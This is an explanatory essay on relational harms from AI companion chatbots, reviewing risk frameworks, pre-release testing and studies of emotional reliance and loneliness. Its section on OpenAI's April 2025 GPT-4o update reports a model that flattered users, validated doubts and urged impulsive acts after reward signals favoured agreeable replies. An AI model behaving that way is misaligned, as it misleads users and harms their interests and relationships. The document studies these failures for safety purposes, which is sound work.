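# The limits of testing and monitoring for AI harms in human relationships

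## Relational harm and the technical approach to managing it

Relational harm is harm that arises through a person's continuing relationship with an AI system, or through AI's effect on relationships between people. In an invented example, a man who lives alone begins talking to a chatbot after work, and soon does so every evening. The replies are friendly and pick up where the last conversation ended. When he mentions an invitation he would rather skip, the chatbot replies that a quiet night in is fine too. Nobody would object to any one of these replies on reading it, but seven months later he has stopped seeing his friends.

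Companies that build chatbots manage risks like this mainly by testing a model before release and monitoring its use afterwards. Critics say this cannot be enough, but they mean different things by that, and some of these claims are much easier to defend than others.

### What counts as relational harm

The man's case combines emotional reliance with the displacement of human contact. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes emotional reliance as an exclusive attachment to the model that harms someone's relationships with other people, their wellbeing or their ability to meet their obligations. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) call roughly the same pattern emotional overreliance. They use "reliance" for the wider habit of turning to an AI system for comfort, which they do not regard as a problem in itself.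 They consider it overreliance when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or when it wears down a person's autonomy.

They also distinguish overreliance, which concerns how someone leans on the system, from relational harm, which concerns what happens as a result. Nguyen and colleagues studied chat histories that 110 adults had donated from two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI. (A companion is any AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sold it for that.) Some behaviour linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%, so counting messages that suggest dependence does not measure harm. The 10.5% figure is also incomplete, because a transcript shows only the harm that leaves a trace in the conversation. A user may never mention, for example, that he no longer sees his friends.

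Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that displacement can erode the skills that friendship needs, as well as the time spent on it. Human relationships involve friction, misunderstanding and repair, which companies typically design these systems to minimize. Someone who gets used to so little friction may find other people harder to put up with. This mechanism is plausible, but Ifländer and colleagues do not measure it.

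Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. This behaviour is not itself a harm, but it becomes one when, for example, it leaves a person who has quarrelled with a partner more convinced they were right and less willing to make up.

Changing or withdrawing a system can also distress its users. Nguyen and colleagues recount the closure of a companion app called Soulmate, whose users described losing a relationship and in some cases reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. This kind of harm is awkward for risk managers because they normally withdraw a product as a last resort to prevent harm, and here the withdrawal causes it.

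Finally, AI systems can harm third parties, such as the friends in the invented case, who lost something without ever opening the app. Ifländer and colleagues point out that a framework built around the individual user has no way to record their loss. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) deals with a more direct harm, in which AI agents help one person manipulate another by exploiting a vulnerability or an imbalance of power between them.

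### How technical risk management works

Technical risk management means identifying, measuring, reducing and tracking risk through tests of a model, changes to it and monitoring of its use. It starts from a definition of risk with two parts, how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In the simplest form,

risk = likelihood × severity.

The most widely cited public guide is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but doesn't specify how to combine them.

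Older industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from the University of Oxford, gives the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That rule works because a crash is a definite event and flight-hours are easy to count. In the case of the man and his chatbot, the harm did not happen on any one evening, and its rate depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose he received 30 replies on each of 210 evenings, or 6,300 in all. A reviewer who grades the replies one at a time finds a fault rate of zero, while counting by user gives a harm rate of one in one.

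NIST organises the work of managing risk into four functions:

- Govern covers the organisation itself: who is responsible, how much risk it will tolerate, how it listens to people outside the development team. It also covers how the organisation retires a system without adding to the risk, which for a companion app would presumably include the grief of its users.
- Map establishes the context. What is the system for, who will use it, what is its business value, and who else could it affect? The answers feed a first decision on whether to build or deploy the system at all.
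- Measure means testing before deployment and regularly during operation, and tracking risks over time. Organisations should also document the risks that they will not or cannot measure.
- Manage means ranking the risks and acting on them. The options run from reducing a risk to accepting it, and include switching a system off.

The Govern function applies across the other three, and NIST does not intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence. The framework states that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use, and that failing to measure a risk does not imply that it is either high or low. NIST is now revising the document, according to a notice in the online edition of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The notice lists changes the White House requested in July 2025, including the removal of references to misinformation, to diversity,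 equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but none aimed at relational harm.

A developer's version is more compact. In October 2025 OpenAI set out five steps for improving ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, with emotional reliance as one of three priority areas alongside suicide and self-harm, and conditions such as psychosis and mania:

1. Define the problem, by mapping the types of potential harm.
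2. Begin to measure it, with test conversations, data from real use and user research.
3. Validate the approach, by having outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions and policies.
4. Mitigate the risk, by further training of the model and by changes to the product.
5. Continue measuring and iterating.

The steps rely on a set of detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and define good and bad model behaviour in them. OpenAI uses the same guides to train the model and to judge whether the training worked, so an omission in a guide affects both the training and the scores. The expert review in step three is the main protection against such omissions. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work in some way.

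The five steps cover NIST's mapping, measuring and managing functions fairly well. They omit most of Govern, and they do not include asking whether a given product should exist or what it should earn money from. One would not expect a post about one model update to cover these matters, so their absence proves little about OpenAI, but it illustrates how a broad framework narrows when a safety team turns it into a working routine. As part of the routine, OpenAI also changed the product around the model, adding reminders to take breaks during long sessions and widening access to crisis hotlines.

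Ziosi and colleagues examine the same process from a safety engineering perspective, dividing it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. An organisation decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, looks for sources of harm, estimates their likelihood and severity, and compares the estimate with the limit. It then either releases the product or reduces the risk and estimates again. Ziosi and colleagues find unsolved problems at every stage for frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models.

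Two of their findings bear on relationships. First, leading developers mostly set their limits by capability, or what a model can do, and use this as a stand-in for risk. This makes some sense for weapons or hacking, where the worry is that the model can help at all, but very little for companionship. Customers want warmth, memory and fluent conversation, and no threshold on these would separate the man in the example from a user who chats happily and still goes out. Second, developers judge many of their controls on short interactions, while the most severe risks, according to Ziosi and colleagues, build up gradually. Their illustration is a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT spread over many separate chats. The case supports the point about time, but it is a weaker example of harm without a faulty reply, because by their own account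 some of the replies contained harmful advice and instructions.

### What "socio-technical" means

The alternative is usually called a socio-technical approach. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024), written for the research institute Data & Society, defines it as viewing society and technology together as one coherent system. For a chatbot, this means treating outcomes as the joint product of the model, its users, the company and the rules around them.

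The term "sociotechnical" comes from British coal mining after the Second World War. A mine owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns were cancelling the gain. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute observed and interviewed the miners. Under the old method, small, stable teams had worked their own tunnels and were paid by weight, and the men's pride and friendships depended on that arrangement. The new machines needed many workers at once, which broke up the teams. Neither the machinery nor the miners were at fault, and the researchers concluded that the owner would have to treat the two as a single unit to recover the lost output.

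Chen and Metcalf argue that socio-technical analysis goes beyond the truism that technology affects society. They say it complements technical analysis, which is still needed to determine whether the code works.

NIST's framework also calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature" and notes that risks can emerge from how people use a system, who operates it and the social setting. It includes people who never use the system among those an organisation should consider. Critics who say that official risk management ignores the social side are therefore wrong about the most prominent official text, so their complaint has to be about practice or about something deeper than the text.

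### Three versions of the claim

The practical version is that testing and monitoring, as developers now carry them out, miss important relational harms. Most writers on the subject accept at least this. Nguyen and colleagues observe that most safety evaluations of language models score a single reply, typically for whether the model refuses a harmful request, and so overlook risks that accumulate across otherwise benign exchanges. Ifländer and colleagues make the same criticism of content moderation, and Ziosi and colleagues make it of controls tested on short interactions. According to Data & Society's annotated reading list *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee found more generally that a narrow view of AI safety gives an incomplete view of which systems are safe. The practical version is also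 the easiest to answer, at least in principle, because developers can run longer and better tests.

The in-principle version of the argument is that no test of a model by itself, however good, can show that the model is safe in relationships. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) comes close to this position. It criticizes training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies and training pushes the model toward the preferred one. The paper argues that these methods are "structurally unable to address cumulative relational harm" because a pair of replies cannot represent the course of a relationship. This is a good argument against working one reply at a time, but it does not apply to a method that works with the whole course of a relationship. The paper itself proposes a "Relational Impact Assessment" to run alongside ordinary training.

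Chen and Metcalf go further, writing that a system can work perfectly and still fail because of how people use it or how it interacts with existing institutions. If that holds for chatbots, the same model giving the same replies could be harmless to a person with a full life and bad for the man in the example, and examining the model alone would not reveal the difference. The premise is hard to deny, but how much it matters depends on how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the person and the setting, which is an empirical question.

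The structural version is a different objection, that treating relational harm as a technical fault hides the business decisions that cause it and who should answer for them. Chen and Metcalf argue that a purely technical lens implies a responsibility that "begins and ends with the technical system". The Data & Society list attributes a related view to Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, that the prevailing technical agenda does not deal adequately with the accountability of AI companies. All of them are writing about AI in general, but Ifländer and colleagues apply the idea to emotional harm, describing the systems involved as performing as designed, optimising for the objectives their makers gave them. On this view, a company that rewards time spent in the app and then tests for emotional reliance is treating a symptom. Better measurement cannot refute the structural version, because it is a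 claim about responsibility, but evidence about what companies actually optimise for could weaken it.

### The case for better tests and better models

Defenders of the technical approach can accept that relational harms are hard to measure but deny that this sets them apart from other harms. Developers once had no routine test for emotional reliance, but in October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add one to the standard safety testing of future models. It also estimated that its latest update had already cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations involving emotional reliance by about 80%.

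Researchers have since begun to address the harms that critics called invisible. Openly available language models satisfactorily detected 12 of the 14 overreliance behaviours that Nguyen and colleagues defined, each in at least one configuration, though performance on the rarer behaviours may not carry over to new users. *Agentic Relationship Harm* provides a benchmark for one form of third-party harm and also tests for the opposite error, in which a model refuses to help the victim. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) proposes choosing a chatbot's replies under an explicit safety requirement on how its relationship with the particular user develops. If this works, engineers could treat the slow build-up that critics describe as a quantity to control.

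Defenders of the technical approach can also draw on safety engineering, which, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, ranks remedies by how reliably they work. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, and information for the user last, because guards fail and people do not follow instructions. A model that does not encourage withdrawal in the first place ranks near the top, while a leaflet about healthy use ranks at the bottom. A change to the model also reaches every user at once, including those with no family, school or doctor to look out for them. People who prefer social remedies need measurement too, to know whether those remedies work.

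This is a strong reply to the practical version, and it may well succeed over time. It has so far done less to answer the in-principle version. OpenAI's figure measures how often replies matched the company's own description of good behaviour, and the detectors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues detect what human readers can see in a transcript. Neither shows whether the man has started seeing his friends again. Settling that would require showing that scores taken from a model, or from its conversations, predict what later happens in the lives of different users in different settings.

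## What repeated conversation with a chatbot does to people

Finding out how chatbots affect users' lives requires studying people. In a randomised trial, researchers assign chatbots to participants at random, so any later difference between the groups comes from either the chatbot or chance. In an observational study, people choose how much to use a chatbot, and the heavy users may have been lonelier from the start. The largest trials have lasted four weeks, and the studies that followed people for a year were observational, so the best evidence about cause covers only four weeks.

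### Setting how much a model seeks closeness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial, by a team at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The trial studied relationship-seeking, which is model behaviour that invites closeness. Here that meant humour, simulated emotion, claims to have lived through things, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

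The researchers could have told the model in writing to be warm or cold, but a participant can override such instructions by asking for something else. They used a steering vector instead. At each of its layers, a language model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model runs:

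new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is a multiplier that sets its strength. At +1 the researchers added one copy of the vector, which made the model warm and sociable. At −1 they subtracted one copy, which made it formal and distant, and at 0 they left the model unchanged. Each participant was assigned a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1.

The team trained v on almost 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that sought closeness with one that avoided it. Training searched for the list of numbers that made the closeness-seeking reply more probable when added and less probable when subtracted. The model was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which is openly available. This matters because nobody outside a company can access the activations of a closed model.

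Kirk and colleagues first checked that the steering multiplier controlled how relationship-seeking the model seemed. In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of this trait rose linearly with the multiplier, and the replies stayed coherent. The team also simulated users who demanded a different style halfway through a conversation, for example by telling the model to act more like a tool. Steered models' scores shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given only written instructions fell by about four points.

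Sycophancy also rose with the multiplier. The average score on sycophancy tests went from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, settings slightly beyond those in the trial. The trial therefore can't separate people's responses to warmth from their responses to flattery.

In the main arm, 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race, talked with their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had a single conversation and answered another survey about a month later. The study randomly assigned each person's dose (the multiplier) but not their exposure (one conversation or a month of them), so comparisons between exposures are weaker evidence than comparisons between warm and cold models. It also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations, which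 made little difference.

### Liking, wanting and wellbeing

Psychologists who study addiction separate "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction a person can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild form of this pattern. The table compares people who used relationship-seeking models (both positive settings) with people who used relationship-avoiding ones (both negative settings). Differences are in points on a 0–100 scale, except in the last two rows, which are in standard deviations (SD).

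| Outcome | Difference | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | Gap shrank |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Gap grew slightly |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Gap shrank |
| Reliance on the model between sessions | +2.7 | |
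| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) | |

People found warm models more engaging than cold ones, but the gap narrowed with repeated conversation. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm models, and half from people finding the cold ones more engaging. People also felt slightly better after talking to a warm model than to a cold one, by 2.5 points, but this benefit wore off too.

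The evidence on whether people come to want these conversations is more mixed. Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose in every condition, somewhat faster with warmer models, but most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. People are often a little sad when something ends, and the researchers measured sadness with a single question. Participants' stated intention to seek AI companionship in future is firmer evidence, because the researchers had also asked about it beforehand and could adjust for those answers.

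Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing for the extra time, yet 44% said goodbye. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. On average, people did not say goodbye significantly more often to warm models than to cold ones, partly because they said goodbye to the coldest model unexpectedly often. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

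For each participant, the researchers then drew one trend line for liking and one for wanting. In 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency formation. One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, or about 4 extra people per hundred. When a warm model having personal conversations was compared with a cold model discussing politics, it was one in 11, or about 9 extra people per hundred. The classification depends on which way each line slopes and not on how steeply, so a slight rise in wanting and a slight fall in liking are enough to count. The pattern is a statistical profile and should not be read as a diagnosis.

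The dial setting had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combination of scores for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, which rules out all but very small average effects in either direction. The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed politics. However, they were no worse off than the single-conversation group, while people who discussed politics had improved relative to that group. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who discussed personal matters missed out on a benefit more than they suffered a direct harm.

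I would not expect — that is, nobody should expect — this design to catch every kind of harm.

The study paid participants from the general public, most of whom are not especially vulnerable, to talk about set topics for a few minutes a day. It therefore doesn't cover the man who talks to his chatbot every evening for seven months, or the rare severe cases. It also compared warm models with cold ones, rather than using a chatbot with not using one.

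### How dose and exposure differed

Engagement, attachment, seeing the model as a friend and wanting future companionship all peaked at a warmth multiplier of about +0.5. They were lower at +1, where the model's displays of emotion seem to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a multiplier of +0.28. Ordinary chatbots were already on the warm side and moving towards the setting with the strongest effects.

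Some effects appeared only with repeated conversations. A single conversation with a warm model had no detectable effect a month later on people's intention to seek AI companionship. It also did not change how strongly they believed AI is conscious, whereas a month of conversations raised that belief by 4.9 points. A single-session study would have measured the warm models' appeal at its peak and missed most of what followed. Developers who train models on preferences from single interactions will tend to overrate warmth for the same reason.

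### When people choose how much to talk

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a trial of similar length on ChatGPT. They asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral chatbot voice or an expressive one) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

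The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that the voice modes had some advantages over text. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, instead reports that the experimental conditions had no significant effects on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whatever their condition.

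This second result, the link between heavy use and loneliness, is a correlation even though it comes from a randomised trial. Participants were randomly assigned a mode and a topic, but they chose how long to talk, and their averages ranged from one minute a day to almost 28. In the March analysis, Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's scores at the start. This accounts for people who were already lonely, but not for someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then both talked more and felt worse.

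The trial also had no control group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but holidays or the season could explain both.

Neither trial found that changing the chatbot's manner had a detectable effect on loneliness. The steering vector affected attachment, but the choice of voice did not. One likely reason is that the vector changed the model's behaviour more, and another is that Kirk and colleagues had about twice as many participants.

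### Do lonely people seek companions, or do companions make people lonely?

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known observational study. It combined a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI with chat histories that 237 of them donated. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026.

Only 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "partner". Those who mainly used it for companionship had lower wellbeing than the rest (a coefficient of −0.48), and the gap was larger among those who used the app intensively or disclosed more about themselves. Overall, though, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing (+0.27). This second pattern did not appear in the chat histories. The survey's measure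 of intensity also includes questions about emotional connection to the chatbot as well as time spent, so it may partly reflect enthusiasm. Still, the result counts against treating hours of use as a simple measure of harm.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that this use weakened the link between a small social circle and low wellbeing, which it should have done if companions made up for missing friends.

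The study surveyed each person only once, so the data fit two opposite explanations. Companions may lower wellbeing, or unhappy people may look for companions and confide in them more. The paper states clearly that it can't distinguish between the two, but the headline of Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), favours the first. The announcement offers plausible mechanisms for it, including that a chatbot has nothing of its own to confide in return and that its makers design it to keep the conversation going.

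A follow-up study by the same group, which includes Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, gives better evidence on whether heavy use or lower wellbeing comes first. For *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the group surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. It predicted continued heavy use, and people who were still heavy users had lower wellbeing, even after adjustment for their initial wellbeing. Companionship also grew out of other uses, as people who used the app intensively at first used it more for companionship later.

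Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the link to displacement. Heavy users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The invented case of the man who stops seeing his friends illustrates this mechanism. The evidence for it is weaker than it could be because the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as current chatbot use and wellbeing. The data show that heavy users saw people less, but not that they had cut back. Someone who had lost friends for other reasons would look the same in the data.

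The effects were also small. The indirect effect of early use on wellbeing, through continued use, was between −0.02 and −0.03 on a standardised scale. An average effect of that size would be hard to detect even in a trial as large as the steering one, though a small average can hide large effects on a few people. 63% of the original participants dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Intensive users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return, and the researchers could only partly correct for this.

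Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year to test whether chatbot use predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts chatbot use. With a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the analysis was exploratory and that the researchers urge caution.

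The evidence that lonely people seek out companions is stronger than the evidence that companions make people lonelier. The first Character.AI survey and the better of Folk and Dunn's two measures support the first claim. The evidence for the second comes from people who chose to use companions heavily and from one survey question. The second claim has not been refuted, though, because no trial described here had people talk to a chatbot for hours a day over many months. The two effects could also reinforce each other, with loneliness leading people to use companions and that use leaving them less time for other people.

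A second Carnegie Mellon project studies how the serious cases develop. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team that is reading court documents from cases of alleged harm to trace how ordinary use of general-purpose chatbots turned into attachment. The team is also building simulated users to talk to chatbots, and has not yet reported results on people. Court cases can show a sequence of events that would be lost in an average, but they can't show how common it is, because people whose use went well do not sue.

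### The evidence of benefit

Many users say that companions help them. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), published in September 2026 by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center after a workshop it organised with Anthropic, lists several benefits, including less loneliness, a safe place to explore one's identity, low-stakes practice of social skills, and support for people who have no other options. It calls the net effect on individuals and society an open empirical question. The report is not independent of the research above, because its authors include the leaders of the Character.AI studies. Two Anthropic employees are also among its authors.

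Data support some of the benefits. Fang and colleagues review earlier studies which found that even short-term chatbot use can reduce loneliness, including one which reports that it helped prevent suicides. In the first Character.AI survey, many participants described emotional support and better moods, though some of the accounts also mentioned dependence and withdrawal. Fortune (2026) reported that loneliness declined in a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot. Attributing such a decline to the chatbot requires a comparison group, because loneliness also fell in the MIT and OpenAI trial for reasons that may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

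Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues ran a preregistered trial comparing a highly supportive chatbot with a random human peer, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* (2026). Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that texting the stranger every day reduced loneliness over time, while chatting with the bot did not.

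The immediate benefits are better established than the lasting ones. In the steering trial, mood improved after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the weeks. Temporary relief can still be worth having, particularly for someone awake and distressed at three in the morning. None of these trials tested whether a chatbot helps people who have nobody else to turn to, which may be the best case for companion chatbots.

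### What the steering trial means for both sides

The work of Kirk and colleagues offers a good deal of support for the technical approach. Engineers can adjust a model's relationship-seeking in small steps without users finding it less helpful. Users also came to like the less relationship-seeking versions more over time. A company could therefore build a less clingy chatbot, and it might lose less commercial appeal than first impressions suggest. However, reducing relationship-seeking as far as possible has its own drawback, given how some people felt after saying goodbye to the coldest model.

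Critics can point out that nobody could have predicted the effects on people from the model's relationship-seeking setting alone. A test that scored replies for relationship-seeking would have ranked the +1 model as the riskiest, but people grew most attached at +0.5. Developers also could not have learned from the score that appeal fades over 20 conversations, or that wellbeing stays the same while attachment changes. Now that the curve relating relationship-seeking to attachment is known, developers can use it to interpret such scores, at least for similar models and users. Their tests would then depend on a study of people, which is close to what the in-principle version of the claim asserts.

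The comparison of topics supports that version more directly. The warmth setting had a larger effect than the topic on whether people felt understood and saw the model as a friend, but the topic had a larger effect on reliance. Warm models raised reliance by 2.7 points over cold ones, while talking about personal matters instead of policy raised it by 8.6. By the fourth week, the gap between the two topics had grown to 10 points. The set of models was the same for both topics, so the gap came from what people talked about.

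## What tests before release measure and what they miss

Kirk and colleagues needed thousands of people and a month of conversations to find out which version of a model people grow attached to. Developers cannot run such a study for every change to a product they update several times a year, so before a release they rely mainly on tests that need no users. The most basic is the static test, which scores a model's replies to fixed prompts.

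### How a static test works

A static test has four steps:

1. Testers collect a set of prompts. Each is either a single message or a stored conversation that ends with a message from the user.
2. The model writes one reply to each prompt.
3. A grader, often another language model, compares each reply with a written policy and marks it as a pass or a fail.
4. The testers divide the number of passes by the number of replies, which gives the pass rate.

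OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test for emotional reliance in which a grading model checks whether each reply breaks the company's policy on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%. On a similar test for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the pass rate rose from 27.3% to 92.6%.

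Tests like these are cheap to run and developers can repeat them exactly, so they are good for comparing one version with the next. With about 1,000 prompts, chance would move a pass rate of 97.6% by roughly one percentage point either way, so gains of 47 and 65 points are too large to be due to chance.

Static tests are much worse at showing how often models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI built both of these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Choosing prompts this way also makes the newer model look better. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of prompts that the first model failed, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%, even though neither is better overall. This selection effect probably explains some of the jump from 50.7%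 to 97.6%.

OpenAI has since developed a way to estimate, before release, how often a model will behave badly in real use, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow their data to be used, removes the old model's reply, has the new model write another and counts the faults. Across 20 types of bad behaviour, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15. Where rates changed a lot from one model to the next, the method predicted the new rate better than the hard-prompt tests did. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

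The method also replays only one reply at a time. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates. That result makes sense if the aim is to count bad replies, but we can learn little from it about people who gradually stop going out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later the company explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

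OpenAI's process at the time had four main kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations used sets of test prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- In spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talked with the model at length to judge how it felt to use.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch. They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
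- A/B tests gave the new model to a small number of users. OpenAI then looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies and their patterns of use.

The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals are used to score the model's replies. This update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

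An invented calculation shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to send her sister an angry message. The main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and an agreeable one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal carries a share w of the total weight, the rewards are:

candid reply = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

agreeable reply = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

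The candid and agreeable replies score equally when w is one third. Training favours the candid reply when w is lower and the agreeable one when it is higher. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even if each signal is useful on its own.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of the process. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the evaluation and A/B test results and launched the model.

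Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation that drew on employees' accounts, reports that users in the A/B test preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that the testers found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI's own account does not go that far. If the testers did identify the problem, the decision to release HH was more at fault than the testing.

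The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. It also committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, release some updates to volunteers first, and announce all updates, even small ones.

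In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, so the earlier rollback had probably removed the worst of the problem but not all of it.

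The case strongly supports the practical version of the claim but only weakly supports the in-principle version, because flattery is visible in a single reply and a static test for it would probably have caught this update.

The A/B test is more troubling because it involved real people and still had a flaw that a larger test would not have fixed. It measured whether users liked the replies and came back, but people tend to like being agreed with. More daily returns counted in the model's favour, though they could equally have been an early sign of reliance.

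### Small effects that add up

The man who stops seeing his friends is a harder case for a tester, because nothing is wrong with any one reply. Suppose that at the start there is a 30% chance on any evening that he will call a friend, and that each evening's chat lowers this chance by 1% of its current value. After n evenings the chance is:

30% × 0.99ⁿ

His chance of making a call on a given evening falls from 30% to 29.7% after one evening and to about 12% after 90, since 0.99⁹⁰ is about 0.40. He goes from about two calls a week to fewer than one, and no reply along the way would have failed a test.

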